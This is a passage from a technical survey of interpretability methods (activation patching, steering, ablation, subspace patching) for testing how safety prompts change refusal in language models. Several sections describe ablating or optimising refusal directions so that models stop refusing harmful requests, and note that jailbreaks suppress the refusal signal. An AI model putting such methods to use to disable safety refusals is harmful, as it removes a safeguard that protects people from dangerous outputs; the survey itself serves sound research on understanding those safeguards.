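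Large models process natural and artificial activations differently. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. Natural activations usually grow in length as they pass through the layers, but the artificial ones often shrank. At the best layer, this difference in growth separated the two with a score of 0.965 to 0.997 in three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In later layers, the growth of the artificial activations approached the natural rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as error correction.

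They found a related pattern for refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Activations during refusals and compliant replies fell into separate basins, which are regions where later layers shrink the differences between activations. Moving only the activation of the first reply token to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse, and later tokens then fell into that basin without further edits. This illustration used only a few requests, but it suggests two opposite errors in patching. Later layers might largely undo a small edit that stays within a basin, while a large edit could cross a boundary that the shift caused by the prompt never reaches.

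### Keeping edits closer to natural activations

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the divergence by changing how an algorithm learns the subspace it will patch. They added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the edited activation, and h* is the average of natural activations that already have the values the edit is meant to produce. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights on this penalty reduced the divergence without reducing the accuracy of the edits. In an artificial ten-class task, training on the penalty alone instead of on behaviour lowered the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%.

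Reducing divergence had a practical benefit in the artificial task. Across 30 training runs, edits that departed further from natural activations transferred less well to classes outside their training set, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. However, the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious differences alike, as Grant and colleagues and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) both point out. A small remaining difference could still activate a hidden pathway.

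Other methods change the path of the edit. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves activations along the curved surface that natural ones occupy instead of in a straight line. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line steering tended to push a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the curve kept them closer. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a generative model on activations, and this model can then guide edited activations towards natural ones.

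These corrections can interfere with mediation analysis. Y(1, M(0)) combines the unprompted projection with everything else that the prompt changed. A correction that makes this combination more typical may also undo some of those other changes, and then the experiment no longer isolates the projection. Estimating Y(1, M(0)) therefore requires some departure from natural activations. A directional patch makes the smallest change that gives the required projection, so it is a better starting point than a more natural-looking edit that also alters the perpendicular part.

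### Steering at 26 and 77 times the natural size

Steering often moves activations much further from natural ones than patching does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured the gap on two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen2.5-7B and translating English into Spanish with Llama-3.1-8B. Each prompt contained ten worked examples and a new query. To hide the task, Shih and colleagues made a matched prompt with the same words but shuffled the answers among the examples.

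They built a steering vector for each task by averaging the outputs of the most helpful attention heads over 45 correct prompts, and chose the layer and strength on separate prompts. They then ran 64 new shuffled prompts per model, edited the activation at the last token, and measured how much the edit favoured the correct answer over an alternative in log-probability. As a reference, they replaced that activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and at every later layer. This produced the correct answer on all 64 prompts, which is unsurprising because the final layer's activation determines the next token. The other results are fractions of the reference gain:

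| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activation, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector, calibrated strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Prompt's own natural change, enlarged to steering size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged to steering size | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Another task's steering vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
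| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The calibrated vectors had lengths of 210.80 in Qwen and 20.22 in Llama. Switching from the shuffled prompt to the correct one moved the activation at that layer by a median of only 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama, so the vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the natural change. When scaled down to the size of the natural change, the same vectors produced less than 2% of the reference effect. Using calibrated steering to measure mediation at this layer would have attributed 54% of the effect to the direction in one model and 82% in the other.

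In the equal-size comparisons, Llama responded only to the steering vector made for its task. The change that the correct prompt produces had no clear effect when Shih and colleagues enlarged it about 26 times, which suggests that steering worked through a different route from the prompt. Qwen responded about equally to several structured directions, so its result isn't specific to the steering vector.

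Shih and colleagues ran two further experiments to test what the vector does. In one, they added it at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtraction removed the task-specific effect until around layer 22 in Qwen and layer 18 in Llama, so there was no sign that the model had quickly converted the vector into a lasting representation of the task. In the other, they changed which of two arbitrary labels stood for the correct answer. The unedited models usually followed the new assignment, but the effect of steering did not reverse with it, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

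These results come from one task and one layer per model, a layer that Shih and colleagues chose because steering worked well there. They also edited activations only at the last token of the prompt. The correct prompt could act through activations at earlier tokens, through several layers together, or through something that later layers construct. When they call the steering edit unnatural, they mean that it is much larger than the matched natural change. They did not estimate how unusual the resulting activation is among natural ones.

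For a safety prompt, the single-layer patch matters as much as the oversized steering vector. The patch had almost no effect, even though it inserted a real activation from the correct prompt. A directional patch at one layer and one token could just as easily miss an effect that passes through the projection at other layers or tokens.

### An edit that the model used as a state

Shih and colleagues also report a much more convincing edit. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written this bit, they edited the activation to represent the opposite value but left the text unchanged. The edit was the average difference between the two states, restricted to 16 of the activation's 3,584 dimensions.

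Because the rules were known, Shih and colleagues could predict the next state if the model used the edited bit. The prediction was correct in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random subspaces. Changing the next move changed the next state accordingly. In another test, they inserted an activation from a real run that had continued differently. The model followed the current move, rather than the inserted run's continuation, in 80% and 90% of cases. The model therefore used the edited value in further computation rather than just outputting it as an answer.

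They then applied steering to the first set of rules. It produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, which looks similar to the other edit's result if we compare only outputs. But the steering edit was more than twice as large, and at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the 16 dimensions that the other edit had used.

Refusal has no equally exact rules, but a researcher can use the same logic. If a projection represents how harmful a request seems, changing it should affect both whether the model refuses and how it answers a question about the request's harmfulness. If changing the projection affects only refusal, a narrower description would fit better.

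### Ranking the interventions

The four common interventions on a direction differ in how much they reveal about a prompt's mechanism. The table lists them from most to least informative about mediation:

| Intervention | Projection it produces | What a change in behaviour supports |
|---|---|---|
| Directional patch | The request's own M(0) or M(1) | An indirect effect of the prompt, if consistency holds |
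| Mean natural shift | Current value plus or minus the prompt's average shift | An approximate average indirect effect |
| Calibrated steering | Current value plus a dose chosen because it works | The direction can control the behaviour |
| Ablation | Zero | The behaviour depends on the direction |

Goel and colleagues used the mean natural shift, which has a realistic size but does not match each request's own shift. Its average effect equals the true one if each response is proportional to the shift and the requests that the prompt moves furthest are no more sensitive than the rest. Refusal often changes abruptly at a threshold, so neither condition is safe to assume. Their experiment is still closer to a test of mediation than most steering studies are.

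Calibrated steering ranks lower because the experimenter chooses the steering strength by its effect on behaviour. But if steering along a direction doesn't change refusal at any strength, a natural shift along that direction is unlikely to explain much by itself, although it might matter in combination with the rest of the prompt.

Ablation comes last because it removes the whole projection, not just the part the prompt added. In the earlier example, the projection was 11 without the prompt and 12 with it, so undoing the prompt's shift moves the activation by 1, while ablation moves it by 12. Ablation can therefore show that refusal depends on the direction even when the prompt does not act by shifting the activation along it, as with the prompt that only lowered the threshold for refusal.

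Zero is also an arbitrary value. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) notes that the edited activation may not be meaningful, and reports that one model produced nonsense under ablation. If that happens, a lower refusal rate is weak evidence about refusal. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers to insert an average activation or one from another input, because both stay closer to the usual distribution. But patching in either one doesn't measure the prompt's indirect effect, because neither is the request's own M(0).

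Deleting a component's information differs from replacing it with information from another input, even when both edits look natural. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that relies on one component to distinguish two inputs. Deleting that component's information should make the classifier assign each label a probability of 50%, whereas substituting the component's value from the other input makes it assign the wrong label a probability of 100%. A mediation analysis needs substitution because it estimates how the prompted model would respond to the value from the unprompted run.

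### Checks on size, distance and direction

The simplest check is to compare the size of the edit with the natural shift. A researcher who steers the model can repeat the experiment at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and more times the shift the prompt produces on each request. Only the result at 1 corresponds to the prompt's own change. If the behaviour changes only at 20 times that size, the experiment has shown that the edit can control the behaviour, but not that the representation mediates the prompt's effect. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows a similar rule in a study of merged models. Above the natural size, it ranks conditions but does not interpret the size of any effect.

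An activation can have a natural size and still be unnatural, so the next check is its distance from natural activations. The library *reward-lens* fits a normal distribution to activations from unedited runs and computes each patched activation's Mahalanobis distance, which is its distance from the mean relative to the natural spread in each direction. By default it flags distances above 2. That threshold is too low for whole activations, because the average squared distance of natural points in n dimensions is n. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical natural activation is about 64 from the mean, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly everything. It is safer to set the threshold using natural activations that were not used to fit the distribution.

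The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is large and harmless if its effect is small, but patching a genuine mediator would also have a large effect. Grant and colleagues suggest a more direct test. They project the edited activation onto a local approximation of the natural region, take the leftover part v, and add v alone to many natural activations. If this barely changes the model's outputs, v probably did not cause the patch's effect. The test can still miss a change that appears only in an untested context.

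*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) steers the activation of one token to change how confident a model says it is, then compares the angle and length of the edited activation with natural variation across 3,000 runs. The smaller of its two main steering strengths keeps the activation within the central 90% of that variation. The larger one puts it slightly outside in angle, with a cosine similarity of 0.992 to 0.994 where the natural range starts at 0.998. The paper nevertheless describes both as within the distribution. The same edits at the next token shift the activation equally far but do not change stated confidence. The size of the shift alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, though the effective edit could still work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

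*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* identifies a weakness in these scores, which examine the activation only where the edit takes place. Finlayson and colleagues' artificial activations had the same mean and covariance as natural ones, so a Mahalanobis distance could hardly distinguish them, yet later layers processed them differently. A researcher should therefore also compare the later activations of patched and natural runs. For Y(1, M(0)), the best natural comparisons are other prompted requests whose projections happen to be near M(0), if any exist.

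The last check is to make edits of equal size in other directions. Random directions are a weak control because models tend to dampen small random disturbances. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that directions for concepts such as wealth and gender produced stronger responses than random ones. On one measure, the most sensitive directions they tested were about 70 times as sensitive as the least. A refusal direction could easily produce a stronger response than a few random directions just because it resembles the differences between ordinary activations.

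Their strictest control reproduces that resemblance. They pair ordinary inputs at random, average the differences between 30 pairs of activations, and scale the result to length one. This is how one computes a difference-in-means direction, except that the pairs have no concept in common. For a safety prompt, a researcher could make 40 such directions, as they did, and move each run's activation along each direction by the same distance as the real patch. Directions for unrelated concepts provide another comparison, which is needed because a vector for a different task can work at least as well as the intended one, as Shih and colleagues found for Qwen. If many structured directions change refusal as much as the refusal direction does, the researcher cannot conclude from the patch that this direction carries the effect. A sensitivity analysis can also use the spread of the control results.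 Even a direction that passes may change refusal through a normally inactive component, the "subspace illusion" that Makelov and colleagues describe.

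## Finding the right direction to patch

To test whether a concept such as refusal or perceived harm is the mediator, a researcher using a directional patch must first use data to estimate a vector of several thousand numbers that represents the concept. If the vector doesn't represent it, the researcher will measure the effect of something other than the claimed mediator, even after running all four conditions correctly.

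### Three ways to estimate a direction

Difference-in-means picks up everything that distinguishes two sets of prompts on average, including topic, length and punctuation. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives an extreme example, a "harm" direction derived from activations at the last token of harmful and harmless instructions. In 71 of 75 training runs, the identity of that token explained the projections onto it, so the direction largely reflected how the instruction ended.

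Closely matched prompts reduce this problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of prompts in which each refused request has a control that differs only in the detail that triggers refusal. Even with these controls, they found more than one refusal direction. In six models, the directions for refusals due to lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions coincide and 0 if they are at right angles.

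A difference-in-means direction can also encode the wording of a refusal separately from the decision to refuse. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) computed the direction from neutral to harmful requests and added it while Gemma-2-9B-IT responded to questions about its system prompt, which it already refused to answer. The model kept refusing, but at twice the natural difference, phrases about harm and danger rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of equal size, the rate was 1.13 to 2.16. A study that detects refusals by searching for stock phrases could mistake such a change in phrasing for a change in the decision.

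A second method is to train a probe, a classifier that tells two sets of activations apart, and use its weights as the direction. Training a probe favors the most reliable separation, which may come from a small feature that the model never uses. With few examples, the direction is also badly underdetermined. Khindkar and Povarova fitted a probe to 10 harmful and 10 neutral prompts in 3,584 dimensions, where, as they point out, any linear classifier achieves perfect separation. The probe's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 with the difference-in-means direction from the same prompts.

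The third method searches for a vector by its effect on behaviour. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find vectors that induce refusal of harmless requests when added and remove refusal of harmful ones when ablated. They also penalised changes to the model's answers to harmless requests under ablation. Ablating these vectors lowered scores on a truthfulness test by 40% less, on average, than ablating difference-in-means directions. The vectors are therefore better for controlling refusal, but the search never used a safety prompt, so it gives no evidence that they are related to the shift such a prompt produces.

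With any method, researchers should estimate the effect on requests they didn't use to choose the direction, layer or position. Suppose 50 candidate directions all have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the best candidate will appear to change the refusal rate by about 11 points on average. Testing that candidate on new requests removes this bias, if they aren't near-copies of the old ones. Makelov and colleagues tested their directions on sentences with different names, objects, places and templates, and found that a search using only a few names overfit.

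### What a patch measures in a linear model

A linear model shows what happens when the direction is slightly or completely wrong. Let the outcome be Y = w · h plus a constant, where h is the activation and w contains the weight of each of its entries. If the safety prompt changes h by D, its total effect through this activation is w · D. A patch along the unit vector d transfers only (d · D)d, so

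patched effect = (w · d)(d · D)

In the mediated effect, (w · d)(d · D), the factor w · d is how strongly the outcome responds to movement along d, and d · D is how far the prompt moves the activation along d. The rest of the total effect, w · D − (w · d)(d · D), counts as the direct effect. A linear model has no interaction, so adding the shift and undoing it give the same answer.

Now suppose that only one direction u matters and that the prompt's shift lies along it. Then w = ku and D = su for some numbers k and s, the total effect is ks, and the patch measures ks(u · d)². It recovers the square of the cosine similarity between u and d:

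| Cosine similarity of d and u | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.3 | 9% |

If half of a prompt's effect appears to pass through "the refusal direction", all of it could therefore be passing through another direction 45 degrees away. If Khindkar and Povarova's probe direction were the true mediator, patching along their difference-in-means direction would recover 46% of the effect. Son and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal, and patching along the direction for one in place of the other would recover between 49% and 63%.

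The squared cosine applies only if w and D both lie along u. When they point in different directions, a patch can also measure an effect that is too large. Let D = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The prompt moves only the first coordinate and the outcome depends only on the second, so the prompt has no total effect (w · D = 0). But patching along the diagonal d = (1, 1)/√2 measures an effect of 1/2, because w · d and d · D both equal 1/√2. Undoing the shift along d leaves the prompted activation displaced by (1/2, −1/2) instead of (1, 0), so the direct effect is −1/2, which cancels the effect measured by the patch.

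The diagonal is also the direction with the largest patched effect. For any w and D, the largest value of (w · d)(d · D) is

(‖w‖‖D‖ + w · D) / 2

and the patch reaches it when d points halfway between w and D. If the cosine similarity between w and D is 0.1, the best direction gives 5.5 times the prompt's actual effect. A low similarity is quite plausible, because a safety prompt changes many features of the activation that have little to do with refusal. Testing on new requests does not help here, since the patch really does have this effect on every request. Anyone who searches for the direction with the largest indirect effect will therefore tend to overstate how much the prompt's own effect depends on it.

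Replacing the whole activation at the same location gives w · D, and comparing this with the single-direction patch shows the discrepancy. If a patch along one direction changes refusal by 30 points and a patch of the whole activation changes it by 2, something else in the activation must be cancelling most of the 30 points.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in language models and called it an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second, so x reaches the output through the third value. The first value varies with the input but never affects the output, so they call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

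Patching the third value from an input of 5 into an input of 1 correctly changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 makes the same change, even though that direction doesn't involve the third value. The patched hidden values are (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This happens because the disconnected first value differs between the two runs, and the patch adds half of that difference to the dormant second value.

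For a real case, Makelov and colleagues used GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. After "Mary and John went to the shop. John handed some milk to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". Earlier work had traced how the model passes on the position of the repeated name, and had found no important role for the MLP in layer 8. They still searched that MLP for a direction that carries the position, using distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that patching it produces the intended change in behaviour. They ran the same search on the residual stream after the layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

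| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. An MLP has many disconnected dimensions that such a direction can use. In GPT-2 Small, it has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations don't affect anything later.

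Refusal directions usually lie in the residual stream, where the problem is less severe. Makelov and colleagues found no direction there that affects none of the later components, so for the table they counted a direction as disconnected if three important attention heads did not read it. But the problem in the linear example arises whenever a prompt moves the activation mostly along directions with little influence on refusal, and this can happen in the residual stream too.

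### The reply and the later debate

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these results as discoveries about representations that are spread over many neurons, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, even the third hidden value, which everyone agrees is responsible for the copying, has a disconnected part. Removing that part from the direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). According to their calculation, patching with this vector from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the test.

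That calculation leaves the vector at a length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length one would make the failure worse, but the linear formula gives the opposite result. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives an output of exactly 5. The genuine direction therefore passes the test, but so does the illusory one, because its connected part points the same way. With only one output, the test cannot distinguish them. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can mislead, but their example doesn't show this in the way they intended.

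Makelov and colleagues similarly concede that rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the illusory direction look genuine and turns the others into a disconnected and dormant pair. In GPT-2, they prefer one description to the other because of independent evidence about what the attention heads and the MLP do. They also consider whether the MLP contains two real representations that normally cancel, but find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

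The other dispute is about how large an effect has to be to matter. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues treat as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing the prediction. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a task, so one that halves the log-odds matters even if it never changes the answer alone. A study of a safety prompt can address both concerns by reporting both the refusal rate and the log-odds. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which each direction was learned from a single pair of facts and not tested on others.

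Later work has moved away from whether "illusion" is the right word. Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from pernicious edits by which pathway an edit activates. Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch reported in 2025 that optimised edits at random locations in a model can work as well as edits where researchers believed they had located the behaviour. This supports the more cautious side of the debate, because a search that can succeed almost anywhere provides little evidence about where the model normally produces the behaviour.

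### Different vectors with similar effects

A related problem with steering is that many vectors can produce nearly the same behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove this for small edits in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Adding a small steering vector v changes the outputs by approximately Jv, where J is a matrix of sensitivities. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them.

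The proof assumes that such a v₀ exists and works for every prompt. Sensitivities vary between prompts, and Makelov and colleagues found no universally ignored direction in GPT-2's residual stream, so the equivalence is probably only approximate. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the equivalence on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector changed trait scores by an average of only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They also compared vectors from difference-in-means with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The two kinds of vector had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but produced scores within 0.27 standard deviations of each other.

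In their formality test on Qwen2.5-3B, a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the raw output scores by 40.93, almost as much as the 43.73 that steering produced. The outputs were therefore far from identical, even though a classifier rated the text as similarly formal. The classifier would also give similar ratings if both vectors had little effect on the trait. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that a coarse behavioural score can't identify a unique direction.

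Two vectors that work equally well for steering can give different results in a mediation analysis. When w = (0, 1), steering with (0, 1) or (1, 1) changes the outcome by the same amount. But if the prompt shifts the activation by (1, 0), patching along (0, 1) correctly finds no effect, while patching along (1, 1) finds an effect of 1/2. Estimating an indirect effect therefore requires knowing how the prompt moves the activation, as well as which vectors change the outcome.

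Steering can also succeed for a reason unrelated to the concept. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built steering vectors from multiple-choice questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When "expected" was always option C, steering towards "expected" raised the score of option C. They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters to different answers. In one arrangement, steering still favoured the old letters by 3.00 on a log-likelihood scale, while its effect on the intended meanings was −0.33. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the effect on the letters.

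The result depended on the task. Results on a dataset of everyday moral judgements favoured meaning over letters, and one of the four models went against the average on a test of logical inference. Studies that measure safety with a "Yes" or "No" verdict should also swap the answers as a check. Gao and colleagues steered their models rather than patching them, but the concentration they found would also matter for patching. If a small part of d drives the outcome while the prompt moves the activation along the rest of d, patching will show an effect that the prompt doesn't have.

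### Harmfulness and refusal

A vector labelled "refusal" may represent the model's assessment of whether a request is harmful or its decision whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, clustered by whether the model refused. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high.

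Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make the model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues designed a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After each request, they added a question asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

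A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional label, and that the direction may only make words typical of refusals more likely. This weakens the half of the test in which the model answers "No", because a direction that promotes that word would produce it even if the model's assessment had changed. The half in which the model answers "Certainly" is stronger, because a vector that only promoted refusal words would not produce that answer.

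The finding that the last token explained most "harm" projections is another reason for caution, because it concerns the same position. Among instructions with the same last token, that study still found a mean correlation of 0.74 between the harm projections of models trained on the same data. Some signal therefore remains when the token is held fixed, but we don't yet know what it represents.

A safety prompt might raise the refusal projection by making a request seem more harmful to the model, or it might raise the projection directly, without changing the model's assessment of harm. Patching the refusal direction would give a large indirect effect in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to patch the harmfulness direction at the instruction's last token and check whether the model's answers about harm change.

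### Several dimensions of refusal

Arditi and colleagues ablated and added a single direction, and concluded that it is necessary and sufficient for refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. A cone here is the set of all combinations of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more.

A model can have a cone of directions that induce refusal even if refusal has a single mechanism. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) is the only relevant direction, adding any vector with positive entries still raises the outcome. Ablation is a stricter test, but it can also succeed along many directions if refusal depends on a threshold and a partial reduction is enough to fall below it.

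Perpendicular directions can still influence each other, because later layers may turn a change along one into a change along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions where intervening on one doesn't change the projections onto the others across layers, and found several that control refusal. This is better evidence for multiple mechanisms than finding perpendicular directions, and it means that a patch along one refusal direction can miss part of a prompt's effect even if the vector is estimated perfectly.

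The natural remedy is to patch a subspace. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length one. The patch becomes

h′ = h_target + UUᵀ(h_source − h_target)

and in the linear model it measures w · UUᵀD. It recovers the whole effect if the subspace contains either w or D. Directions that overlap have to be made perpendicular first, since adding up separate patches along them would count the overlap twice.

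Patching a larger subspace can also reveal cancellation. In the example with D = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), patching the whole plane gives the correct answer of zero, while patching the diagonal gave 1/2. But extra dimensions help only if they include the parts that cancel. Makelov and colleagues still found the illusion when they searched for 100-dimensional subspaces.

Patching a larger subspace supports a less specific claim. With one direction, the claim is that the prompt raises a particular number and that this causes refusal. A single number can't describe a shift in five dimensions, and two prompts could both act "through the refusal subspace" by moving the activation in opposite ways. As the subspace's dimension k approaches the activation's full dimension n, the patch replaces the whole activation, and the claim becomes only that the effect passes through those layers and positions.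 In a linear model, a random k-dimensional subspace recovers k/n of the effect on average, which is about 0.1% for 5 dimensions out of 4,096. Researchers can compare their subspace with others of the same size and report how the estimate grows as they add each dimension.

### Choosing the causal variables

Causal inference starts from variables that someone has already defined, so no formula can establish that a vector should be called "refusal". The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2016 that it makes little sense to ask whether obesity causes death until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, because diet, surgery and illness would have different consequences. Similarly, "more refusal" could mean more apologies, fewer useful instructions or a different assessment of the request, and a researcher would choose different training examples for each and get a different vector.

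Causal abstraction is an attempt to make such choices testable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a neural network. The researcher specifies the simple model and a map from the network's activations to the simple model's variables. The simplification is exact if changing a variable in the simple model always predicts the result of the corresponding change in the network. Mediation analysis is a special case in which the simple model has three variables, here the prompt, the perceived harm and the refusal.

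Wu and colleagues describe the usual score for approximate cases, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the percentage of patches whose outcome the simple model predicts correctly. For a safety prompt, the simple model might be that the language model refuses a request whenever its perceived harm exceeds a threshold, and that the prompt lowers this threshold. The simple model would then have to predict the effect of exchanging projections between many pairs of requests, with and without the prompt. This test is stricter than measuring an average indirect effect, because errors on different requests don't cancel.

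A high score can still be uninformative. Wu and colleagues note that a model in which one variable holds the final answer will fit any network that produces that answer. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched to any algorithm. Requiring a linear map, such as a projection onto a direction, avoids this second problem but relies on the assumption that the network represents concepts linearly.

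Some judgement therefore remains, but researchers can at least open it to challenge by publishing the prompts that define the direction, the rule for labelling a response as a refusal, and a sample of hand-labelled responses. A reader who thinks the direction tracks frightening vocabulary can then build another direction from harmless requests with the same vocabulary and test whether patching it removes as many refusals.

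## Other pathways through the network and the generated text

Even when a patch uses the right direction, it changes only some of the routes through which a safety prompt affects the reply. The other routes make up the bypass, and the size of an indirect effect depends on the signals they carry while the patch is applied.

When the mediator is an attention head, the bypass includes the other heads in its layer and the residual connection, which carries the existing stream past all the heads. Changes to the stream can persist through many layers. For example, the steering vectors of Shih and colleagues lost their effect if the experimenters subtracted them before the late layers.

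The prompt's influence can also bypass a patch through other token positions. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told Qwen2.5-7B not to use a particular word when answering a question. Rana then replaced the activation at the position where the answer begins, using the activation from a run without that instruction. Replacing it after any of the first 18 layers changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01 on average. On prompts where the model had obeyed, replacing it after the second-to-last layer raised the probability by 0.24, and after the last layer by 0.38. This last figure is the instruction's whole effect on the word's probability, because the final activation alone determines the next token's probabilities. The last layer alone therefore restored more than a third of the effect by using information about the instruction from other positions. These results correct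 a first version of the experiment, in which Rana's code reused a cache that earlier patches had altered.

Inducing refusal can require patching more token positions than removing it. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B two-option questions with an instruction either to answer or to withhold the answer. Copying the last position's activation from the answering run into the refusing run produced the correct answer every time. In the reverse direction, copying one position never produced an explicit refusal, but copying the last three did in 84% of cases. Patching only the final token would therefore have suggested that the activation shift caused by the instruction could not produce refusal without the instruction.

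### Interaction between the mediator and the bypass

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an exact formula for the mediated interaction when the outcome is a smooth function of the residual stream, as log-odds are:

mediated interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

As before, δ_M is the change in the mediator's contribution to the stream and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it. H̄ is the matrix of the outcome's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the outcome is (m + b)² and the prompt raises m from 0 to 2 and b from 0 to 3. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the interaction is 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Calculating the interaction directly from the four outcomes, which are 0, 4, 9 and 25, also gives 25 − 9 − 4 + 0 = 12.

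The interaction is zero in the additive case described earlier, and also if the prompt leaves either the mediator or the bypass unchanged. For a directional patch, δ_M equals s d, where s is the natural shift, so the interaction is s times dᵀH̄δ_B. The factor dᵀH̄δ_B measures how much the prompt's other changes alter the outcome's sensitivity to the projection.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these terms for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing between two names, as in the sentence about Mary and John. Their corrupted prompts used new names and repeated none of them. The effects below are changes in the model's log-odds preference for the correct name.

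| Head | Pure indirect effect | Interaction | Total indirect effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

L9H9 copies the correct name towards the output. Adding its contribution to a corrupted run helps more than adding any other head's, but removing it from a clean run has an effect of only 0.294, because the rest of the model largely compensates for its absence. L5H5 helps to track the repeated name, and its contribution is almost useless in a run where no name repeats.

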